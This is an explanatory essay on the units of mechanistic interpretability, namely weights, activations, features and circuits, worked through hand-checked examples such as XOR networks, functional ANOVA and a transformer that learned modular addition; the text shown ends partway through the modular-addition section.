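# Features, circuits, weights and activations as units for understanding neural networks

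## What weights, activations, features and circuits are

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers gradually until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The people who run the training choose the procedure but do not directly choose the rule the network learns, so a network can recognise a dog or continue a sentence without anyone being able to explain how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this by studying a network's internal parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

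*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) recounts that when David Rumelhart and his colleagues published the training method called backpropagation in 1986, they inspected each weight and activation in their small networks and compared the learned procedure with human intuition about the task. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, too many for anyone to inspect one at a time, so anyone who wants to explain such a model must first choose which units to use in the explanation. The usual choices are weights, activations, features and circuits. These terms overlap, and researchers do not always distinguish between the several meanings of "feature".

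### One layer, worked by hand

Most networks are stacks of layers, and a typical layer computes

y = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, W is a grid of weights, b is a list of offsets (biases), and f is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice for f is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose training has settled on a W with rows (1, −1) and (2, 1), and on b = (0, −1). The layer's outputs are then

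y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For the input x = (3, 1), the layer outputs y = (2, 6). For x = (1, 2), the sum for y₁ is −1, which the ReLU sets to 0, so y = (0, 3). The activations y change with the input while the weights W stay fixed.

The entries of W are weights, numbers that training sets and that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. (A "parameter" is a weight or a bias.) The entries of y are activations, the numbers a network computes internally for a particular input. A weight stays the same from one input to the next, but its effect can vary. If the weight from x₁ to y₁ increases from 1 to 1.5, y₁ increases from 2 to 3.5 on the input (3, 1). On (1, 2), y₁ stays at zero because 1.5 − 2 is still negative and the ReLU turns negative values into zero.

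Each output position of this layer is a neuron. The word is stricter than it looks: Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve it for positions that the architecture itself makes special, for instance because a ReLU acts on them one by one. Without the ReLU, one could scramble the outputs with any invertible matrix M, put M⁻¹ into the weights that follow, and have an identical network whose individual positions held quite different numbers. There would be no point in asking what position 17 stands for. (Some writers, Mueller and colleagues among them, call any entry of an activation vector a neuron.)

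### Programs and memory

A much-used comparison comes from Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). He likens the study of a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the engineer has the machine code and no source code. The parts match up like this:

| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| The compiled program (its binary) | The weights |
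| The processor or virtual machine that runs it | The architecture |
| The contents of memory during a run | The activations |
| A variable, or a memory location | A neuron, or a direction |

A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case, with all the weight on that neuron.

On one reading, the comparison between neural networks and computer programs suggests studying the weights. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes them as the fundamental thing to understand and compares them to assembly instructions. Olah wants a program-like description because nobody can understand a network by trying inputs. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the weights are a finite description that covers all of it. Considering only realistic inputs, as he once favored,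 would still leave far too many, he argues, because an arbitrary object can enter any photograph from any side.

A line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y hold. Similarly, a weight of 2 between two neurons is meaningless until someone has worked out what both neurons represent. Olah therefore concludes that the central task is arguably to find the network's variables, which means dividing the activations into pieces that people can understand separately. The goal is still to explain the weights, but that requires understanding the activations first. He allows an exception for transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) with only attention layers, where one can describe the operations directly in terms of the model's inputs and outputs and skip the variables in between.

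The comparison with a compiled program is imperfect because a programmer chose the variables in the program's source code, whereas nobody chose a network's variables. A compiled binary also divides into instructions, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a network's parameters form one long vector with no obvious division into parts. It is an open question whether a trained network has a definite set of variables to recover.

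### Neurons that mix meanings

Neurons were the natural first choice of unit, and sometimes a single neuron is a useful one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes curve-detecting neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. Images optimised to activate such a neuron as strongly as possible contained curves, and synthetic curves activated it only near the expected orientation. When the researchers set all the weights by hand, following their understanding of how curve detection worked, the result closely resembled the original.

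The same network contains a neuron that activates on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it clearly show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so the neuron isn't detecting something the three have in common. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons prevent researchers from interpreting the weights between them. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

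Some researchers still defend neurons as the unit of analysis. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists what researchers gave up by moving away from neurons, though it takes no side on whether they are the better unit. A neuron is part of the model itself, and researchers can read it without training anything in between. They can also remove it to see what changes, and another team can repeat the reading on a later version of the model and compare. Every alternative described below adds a trained component between the researcher and the network.

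### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The leading explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, in directions that overlap. (Feature means, for now, a property of the input that the network represents.) If each feature i has a direction dᵢ and is present with strength zᵢ, the activation vector is

a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

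A space with n dimensions can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features represented by nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference is small if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in a network that compressed five features into two numbers, h = Wx, and recovered them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature present at strength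 1 also produces a value of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the two further away. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a small negative bias can remove the positive interference. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far results from such toy models apply to real networks. There is suggestive evidence in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a neuron that cleanly detects cars in one layer and, in the next, the car feature spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

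A neuron can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a small calculation in which one on-off neuron helps predict which of four equally likely tokens (pieces of text), A, B, C or D, comes next. If the neuron activates only for A, the network is certain about A and must guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it activates for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, even though no directions overlap. This was part of their reason for giving up on training language models to have clean neurons and looking for features in finished models instead.

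Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

a ≈ b_d + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …, with s = ReLU(W_e(a − b_d) + b_e)

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths sᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 entries, and the largest they trained had 131,072. Training uses only the activations and does not depend on what the rest of the network does with them, so an entry's effect on the network's output can serve as a separate check.

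A transcoder is a close relative. Transformers alternate attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, with MLP layers, which contain the neurons. An MLP transcoder imitates the input-output behaviour of one MLP layer, using units that are mostly inactive:

TC(x) = W_dec s + b_dec, with s = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

A transcoder is trained to minimise ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus the same kind of sparsity penalty as a sparse autoencoder. It predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input and so redescribes a state of the network. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, compared the two by examining 50 features from each without knowing which features came from which. They judged 41 of the transcoder's features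 and 38 of the sparse autoencoder's interpretable, too small a difference to favour either at that sample size.

### A circuit needs nodes

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation, consisting of some units and the connections between them that together account for some behaviour. The glossary of Olah and colleagues defines the nodes as neurons or directions and the edges as the weights between them. If the nodes are directions, the edge between two of them is the weight matrix multiplied by the direction at each end.

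That definition lets the investigator choose the nodes, and the choice changes the circuit. In the worked layer, x₁ and x₂ could be activations from an earlier layer. If the nodes are neurons, y₁ has two incoming edges, with weight 1 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The nodes could instead be the directions (1, 1), in which both inputs rise together, and (1, −1), in which x₁ rises as x₂ falls. The edge from (1, 1) to y₁ then has weight 1 − 1 = 0, and the edge from (1, −1) has weight 1 + 1 = 2. The same two weights now make a circuit with a single connection, from the difference between the inputs. This circuit would seem more natural to anyone who knew that x₁ and x₂ were, say, brightness on the left and on the right.

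Mueller and colleagues organise their survey around the choice of unit. One can build a causal graph of a model from neurons, attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer), whole layers, groups of neurons or arbitrary directions. One could in principle list all 2ⁿ subsets of n neurons, but not all directions, so finding good directions requires an extra tool such as a classifier or an autoencoder. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that analyses that start from the wrong units are doomed. Instead of the usual units, it proposes products of two vectors, one for an item and one for the role the item plays. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that recent circuits often have learned sparse features as their nodes. Such a circuit inherits the strengths and flaws of the dictionary its features come from.

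### Explanations of one input and of all inputs

A local explanation describes what a network does on one input or a narrow set of inputs. A global explanation describes a part's role across all inputs of a stated kind. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment on one sentence, which shows that an earlier feature for Polish surnames helped to activate a feature late in the model. This explanation is local because the experiment does not show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish-surname feature is active in other sentences where the later feature is not.

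With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j at the same position in the text is a product:

sᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The strength sᵢ(x) depends on the input. The other factor is the product of the direction that feature i writes and the direction that feature j reads. It is fixed for each pair of features, so it can be computed without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues similarly multiplied the reading direction of one early feature in the language model GPT-2 small by the vector for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". With sparse autoencoders on either side of an MLP layer, a connection can't be separated into an input-dependent factor and a fixed one. The layer's own neurons sit between the autoencoders, and the strength of the connection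 depends on which neurons are above zero, as in the worked example, where the altered weight mattered for one input and not for the other.

The fixed number describes the transcoder, though, which researchers trained on a sample of text. It applies to the network across inputs only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the network well. A network's original weights can also mislead when a nonlinear function comes between them. Voss and colleagues multiplied weights across successive layers of InceptionV1, ignoring the ReLUs, to see how early neurons affect neurons that detect object boundaries. The product showed almost no connection from neurons that detect fine-grained texture, because those neurons excite the boundary detector in some pictures and inhibit it in others, and the two effects cancel in the summed weights.

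### What people mean by "feature"

Researchers use the word "feature" in at least three ways. Some mean a computational primitive, which is a variable in the algorithm that the network implements. A perfect decompilation of the network would recover these variables. Olah leans this way when he suggests that features are whatever independent units a representation divides into. But there may be no single clean algorithm, and people may fail to recognise it if there is one.

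In everyday research, "feature" usually means, more loosely, a salient property of the input, such as the language of a text, that the model represents and whose representation can be manipulated to change the model's behaviour in a sensible way. Claims about features in this sense are easier to test but weaker, because a model can represent a property, and its behaviour can change when the representation is manipulated, even if the property is not a basic variable in the model's algorithm.

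Some theoretical models assume their features. Elhage and colleagues wrote the five features of the pentagon experiment into the input themselves, so they didn't need to define a feature there. Elsewhere in the same work, they considered defining a feature as any function of the input, but this seemed too broad because a blend of cat and car would count. Limiting features to properties humans understand seemed too narrow, since a protein-folding network might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

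Different meanings of "feature" can pick out different things in the same network, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network that sorts traffic signs has a layer with colour on one axis (red is +1, blue is −1) and shape on the other (round is +1, triangular is −1). A dictionary with the entries *red*, *blue*, *round* and *triangular* describes every sign with two entries at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. A dictionary with one entry per kind of sign, such as *red and round*, describes every sign with a single entry at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so a sparse autoencoder will favour the second because its penalty is lower. But if the next layer uses colour by itself, then colour is a primitive of the algorithm, and the second dictionary has no entry for it. That dictionary is still of some use because it sorts the inputs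 into four cases that a tester can check one by one.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion to the use of "feature" for two things that philosophers of mind routinely distinguish, the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal object that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what it stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Whether a language model represents facts about the world or only patterns of words is a question about content. It is separate from the question of what kind of vehicle carries that content, and evidence on one can leave the other unanswered.

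The dispute about units is mostly a dispute about vehicles. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list the technical definitions in circulation among people who study model internals:

- individual neurons;
- linear directions in the space of activations, along which some property varies;
- dictionary elements, the entries that a sparse autoencoder learns, which they call the dominant current usage;
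- circuit components, the nodes of a subnetwork that causally contributes to a behaviour.

Their own definition is purely geometric. Any subspace of a representation counts as a feature, and determining what it means takes further evidence. They contrast all of these definitions with causal representation learning, a neighbouring field that starts from the world instead of the model. Researchers in that field assume that some true set of underlying factors generated the data, and study the conditions under which they can recover those factors.

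Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct set of units to find. Sparse autoencoders yield coarser or finer features depending on the experimenter's settings, and many researchers treat this as a defect because they assume a true list of features exists. Biologists, by contrast, explain an organism by its organs, cells or molecules without assuming that one of these is the real level. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and intervene for the purpose at hand.

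That seems right for the inputs already examined, but researchers usually want to understand other inputs too, and rival decompositions can differ on those. For a red traffic sign so worn that its shape reads as zero, the dictionary of properties needs one entry at strength 1, while the dictionary of whole signs needs *red and round* and *red and triangular* at 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41. The dictionary of properties now has the lower penalty, which reverses the earlier order. A sparse autoencoder trained mostly on worn signs would have found colour and shape in the same network. Experiments on the model have a similar limit. Joshi and colleagues point out that if researchers ablate a circuit (remove it, or replace its values with zero or an average) and the behaviour changes, they have learned only what that ablation does on the prompts they tried.

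For any proposed explanation of a network, whether a list of neurons, a dictionary, a circuit or a reading of the weights, we can ask what makes its unit the right one and which inputs the explanation depends on.

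## A regression and a small network that compute the same function

Exclusive-or (XOR) is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A regression equation can compute it, as can a neural network with two hidden units (units between the input and the output). Both are small enough to check by hand, so XOR is convenient for comparing the terms a person writes into an equation with the features a network learns.

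The regression is

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

Each item in the sum is a term, and the number in front of it is its coefficient. The terms x₁ and x₂ are main effects, because each involves a single input. The product x₁x₂ is an interaction term. The equation needs it because the effect of one input depends on the other. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises y by 1 when x₂ is 0 and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is 1.

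Here are two networks that compute XOR as well:

Network A: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

Network B: g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), g₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = g₁ + g₂

Kang, in *L2 deep feedforward networks*, a set of lecture slides, solves XOR with the weights of network A. Only four inputs are possible, so one table covers everything:

| x₁, x₂ | x₁x₂ | A: h₁, h₂ | B: g₁, g₂ | y (all three) |
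|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In network A, h₂ equals x₁x₂ in every row and h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, so the network matches the regression piece by piece. Network B's units respond to "x₁ without x₂" and "x₂ without x₁", and neither equals x₁x₂. No function of these units, linear or nonlinear, can recover x₁x₂, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same activations but have different values of x₁x₂. Network A discards information too. When only one input is on, its hidden layer doesn't show which, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations.

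Ablation also distinguishes the two networks. Setting h₂ to zero in network A changes only the output for (1, 1), from 0 to 2, just as deleting the interaction term from the regression would. Setting g₁ to zero in network B changes only the output for (1, 0).

### Inputs that are not in the table

All three formulas also accept inputs between 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5), the regression gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. In network A, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. In network B, both units and the output are 0. Network A's output depends only on the sum of the inputs, rising until the sum reaches 1 and then falling. Network B computes the distance |x₁ − x₂|.

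We can't work out which of these answers to expect from the table's four rows, but we can from the weights and architecture, which together determine the output for every input. Regressions have the same problem with unseen inputs. The equation y = (x₁ − x₂)² also fits all four rows, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, but at (0.5, 0.5) it gives 0 instead of 0.5. The modeller picked one equation over the other before looking at any data.

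### What a regression term has that a learned feature lacks

The modeller names a regression term in advance. Nobody has to investigate what x₁x₂ stands for, whereas someone has to examine h₂ on various inputs to discover that it matches the product, and even then the match holds only on the four inputs. (At (0.5, 0.5) the product is 0.25 and h₂ is 0.)

A regression term also has a single coefficient, and sufficiently rich data identify it, which means that only one value fits. Here the coefficient of x₁x₂ must be

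y(1, 1) − y(1, 0) − y(0, 1) + y(0, 0) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

If the data never included (1, 1), the product would be 0 in every row, and a coefficient of −2 would fit no better than 500. Adding x₁² to the equation would also leave the coefficients of x₁ and x₁² undetermined, because their columns of data would be identical.

The weights around a hidden unit are not identified in this way, however much data there is. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights and bias of h₂ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The unit becomes ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10), with an outgoing weight of −0.2, and network A's output is the same as before on every possible input. In general, for any positive α,

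(a/α) · ReLU(αw·x + αb) = a · ReLU(w·x + b)

We can also swap h₁ and h₂, along with all their weights, without affecting the output. A layer of n units has n! such orderings. Swapping works with any nonlinear function in place of the ReLU, but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that rescaling depends on a property of ReLU and its close relatives, and fails for smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. In a ReLU network, a statement like "this weight is large" therefore means little on its own. It is safer to describe a unit by quantities that rescaling doesn't change, such as the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, which is −2 for h₂, or the line where the unit switches on, which is x₁ + x₂ = 1 for h₂.

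*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two ReLU networks that compute the same function must have the same weights, apart from reordering and rescaling. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that other networks have further symmetries, and that these networks aren't vanishingly rare. Networks A and B are not related by any such symmetry, because they compute different functions that agree at four points.

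Several explanations can fit a network even when its weights are fixed. In network A, h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so we could call it a count of the inputs that are on. We could also call it OR, if we care only whether it is above zero, and then the network computes "at least one, but not both". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR and listed all its subnetworks. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, consistently with the units feeding into it, and found about 536 readings per circuit on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as one of the algorithms predicted. They found 159 perfect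 matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. The test for circuits was lenient. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers on slightly noisy 0s and 1s, and circuits that do this can still behave differently on other inputs, as networks A and B do. But researchers who study larger models often accept circuits on similar grounds. Méloux and colleagues deliberately took the term "identifiability" from statistics, and they leave open whether explanations need to be identifiable.

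### The interaction term depends on the coding

So far the regression looks like the more definite of the two descriptions. But its terms depend on how the modeller writes the inputs. Suppose we code "off" as −1 instead of 0 and keep 1 for "on", so that s = 2x − 1. Substituting x = (1 + s)/2 into the regression gives

y = (1 − s₁s₂)/2

The main effects have vanished, and the interaction coefficient has changed from −2 to −½. The function is the same everywhere and still gives 0.5 at the midpoint, which is now (0, 0).

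After recoding, a linear readout can recover the new interaction term from either network, because s₁s₂ = 1 − 2y and y is a weighted sum of hidden units in both. The term is 1 − 2h₁ + 4h₂ in network A and 1 − 2g₁ − 2g₂ in network B. The claim that A contains the interaction and B does not is therefore true only of the product in the 0/1 coding. However we label the inputs, B still has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

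Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, describe this as a general problem with products in regressions. One can subtract any constants α and β from the two inputs before multiplying them, then adjust the other coefficients so that every prediction stays the same. For XOR, subtracting ½ from each makes the main effects disappear. The coefficients are identifiable once the modeller has settled on a form, but they aren't necessarily meaningful. The same goes for logical operations that seem to involve different interactions. In the −1/1 coding,

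AND = (1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂)/4

OR = (3 + s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂)/4

The interactions are the same size with opposite signs, and each is a scaled XOR apart from the main effects and the constant.

### Terms for any function, given a distribution

Functional ANOVA is a way to choose among these descriptions by rule. It applies to any function, including one computed by a network whose designers never wrote down a term. For two inputs, it splits the function into

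f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

and requires that each term contain nothing that a simpler term could express. More precisely, the average product of a term with any function of fewer of its variables must be zero. This makes f₁₂ a pure interaction. The average is over a stated distribution of inputs, so the terms depend on which inputs are common.

Wassily Hoeffding worked out the case of independent inputs in 1948. In 2007, Hooker extended the method to dependent inputs, weighting the calculation by how often each combination of inputs occurs. He did this because common diagnostics can put too much emphasis on rare combinations, where a fitted model may extrapolate badly.

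XOR shows how much the distribution matters. If the inputs are independent and each is 1 with probability p, the decomposition is

y = 2p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(x₁ − p) + (1 − 2p)(x₂ − p) − 2(x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

At p = ½, the main effects are zero and we get the −1/1 regression. As p approaches 0, the terms approach those of the original 0/1 regression. At p = 0.1, the main effects account for 78% of the variance in y and the interaction for 22%, because when both inputs are usually off, adding them nearly always gives y. Changing p doesn't change the function or the weights of any network that computes it.

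If only the four inputs occur, networks A and B have the same terms because they have the same outputs. If the inputs are instead spread evenly over the unit square, their terms differ. The regression still has no main effects. For network B, the main effect of x₁ is x₁² − x₁ + 1/6, so the output tends to be lower when x₁ is near the middle of its range. Network A has the opposite main effect, −(x₁² − x₁ + 1/6). Functional ANOVA can therefore distinguish two mechanisms only if the chosen distribution includes inputs on which their outputs differ.

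Like the regression, the method needs data that covers many combinations of inputs. In *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) give an explicit formula for 0/1 inputs under any distribution, and prove that the coefficients are unique if every combination of inputs can occur. Often some combinations can't. For example, if x₁ means "the car is red" and x₂ means "the car is blue", they will never both be 1, so their interaction is undetermined. The researchers choose a decomposition by adding a penalty that favours simple ones, and they acknowledge that no choice is uniquely best. For continuous inputs, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* that main effects and pairwise interactions often captured most of the variance in models trained on tables of data.

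### Networks built from explicit terms

One can also build the terms into the network from the start. The neural additive models that Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, introduced use a separate small network for each input and add up the results:

y = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

(For a yes-or-no prediction, a fixed function then turns the sum into a probability.) Each fᵢ depends on one number, so a person can plot it, and the plots together describe the model exactly. The weights inside each small network are as ambiguous as those of network A, but a reader of the plots doesn't need them. Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another would leave the sum unchanged, so the researchers removed this ambiguity by shifting every curve to average zero over the training data and adding the averages they removed to β.

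This model can't compute XOR. In any sum of one-input functions, y(0, 0) + y(1, 1) must equal y(0, 1) + y(1, 0), and for XOR the two sides are 0 and 2. If all four inputs are equally common, such a model minimizes squared error by outputting ½ every time. On real data, the accuracy lost by leaving out interactions varies. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the additive model scored 0.830 and an unrestricted network 0.832, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In predicting California house prices, the additive model's error was 0.562, against 0.492 for the unrestricted network and 0.728 for linear regression.

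Adding networks that take two or more inputs, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), restores interactions. This allows XOR again, but it also makes the division into terms ambiguous again, because f₁₂ can absorb any part of f₁ and f₂. Lengerich and colleagues solve this for functions that can be written as tables. Their algorithm moves the average of each row and column of an interaction table into the main effects, then moves the averages of the main effects into the constant. For example, if the interaction is −2x₁x₂ and all four inputs are equally common, the row for x₁ = 1 has an average of −1, which cancels the main effect of x₁. The column averages of what remains are ½ and −½, which turn the main effect of x₂ into a constant ½. The result is the −1/1 regression, with only the constant ½ and an interaction. When Lengerich and colleagues applied the algorithm to additive models with interactions fitted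 to real datasets, some of the resulting effects contradicted those a reader would have seen before.

Explicit interactions also make some explanations much harder to compute. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a prediction however the others vary within a given range. For a purely additive model, the number of formal checks needed to find this set grows in proportion to the size of the problem. If the model includes interactions, even if each involves only a small, fixed number of inputs, the worst case is as hard as for an unrestricted network, and the number of checks can grow exponentially. The search becomes manageable again if the interactions divide the inputs into small separate groups. In one test on bicycle rentals, the accuracy of models with interactions rose from 0.916 to 0.930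 as the largest interactions grew from two inputs to four, but explanations became substantially harder to find.

### The last layer as a regression, and "feature learning"

An ordinary network contains a regression from its hidden layer to its output. The output of network A is a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂. If we hold the hidden layer fixed, h₁ and h₂ are ordinary regressors, and the four rows of data identify their coefficients as 1 and −2. The same procedure gives 1 and 1 for network B. Training differs from regression in that it also determines the regressors.

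It doesn't have to. One can leave the hidden layer at its random starting weights and train only the output coefficients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a model in which no feature learning occurs. Theorists use "feature" here in yet another sense, which Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, contrast with its use in mechanistic interpretability. For each input x, take the list of numbers that describe how much the network's output would change if one nudged each parameter slightly. This list, the gradient ∇f(x), is the feature vector of x. Multiplying the lists for two inputs entry by entry and adding up the results gives the neural tangent kernel:

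K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The kernel measures how much a small training step that raises the output for x would also raise it for x′. Feature learning, in this sense, means that the kernel changes during training. The outgoing weights contribute the dot product of the two inputs' hidden activations to the kernel. For (0, 1) and (1, 0), this is 1 in network A and 0 in network B. Adjusting A's outgoing weights to raise the output for one of these inputs therefore raises the output for the other by the same amount, while doing so in B doesn't change the other output.

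In very wide networks with a standard choice of scale, the kernel barely changes during training. Theorists call this lazy training, and it amounts to a regression on the features the network started with. Outside this regime, the hidden features change substantially. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that scaling down a network's output encourages feature learning even at ordinary widths, and scaling it up discourages it. Theorists disagree somewhat about the terminology. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define meaningful features that evolve during lazy training, even though the individual hidden units stay random.

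Kunin and colleagues consider the kernel definition precise but of limited help in interpreting a network, and the interpretability definitions more informative but mathematically imprecise. The two kinds of definition can also give different results for the same network. A wide enough layer of random ReLU units will almost certainly map the four XOR inputs to four linearly independent activation vectors, so some weighted sum of the units equals x₁x₂ on all four inputs. An interpretability researcher could find that direction and call it a feature, even though training never changed the layer.

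## A network trained on modular addition, explained from its weights

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a clock face, 10 + 3 is 1, because the hours start again after 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. As with XOR, the set of inputs is finite and researchers can check all of them, but the networks that learn modular addition have hundreds of neurons.

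In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. It had one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons, and it turned each number into a 128-entry vector, its embedding. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted these pairs but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

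### Addition as rotation

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Pick a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and the wrapping takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the same point. Two trigonometric identities give the combined angle:

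cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Finally, each candidate answer c gets a score, or logit:

cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take p = 5, k = 1, a = 2 and b = 4. Each step around the circle is 72°, so 2 sits at 144°, with coordinates (−0.809, 0.588), and 4 sits at 288°, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The identities give (0.309, 0.951), which is the point at 72°, where 1 sits. The scores are:

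| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The top score goes to c = 1, the remainder of 6 divided by 5.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers among the 113 candidates score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues retrained it from four other random starting points, the new networks used different ones, with three or four frequencies each.

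### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Some of the evidence came from the weights alone. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were sizeable, and the later layers made significant use of five of these. Nanda and colleagues also multiplied the two weight matrices between the neurons and the logits. The resulting matrix contains the virtual weight, or direct connection strength, from each neuron to each candidate answer. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size.

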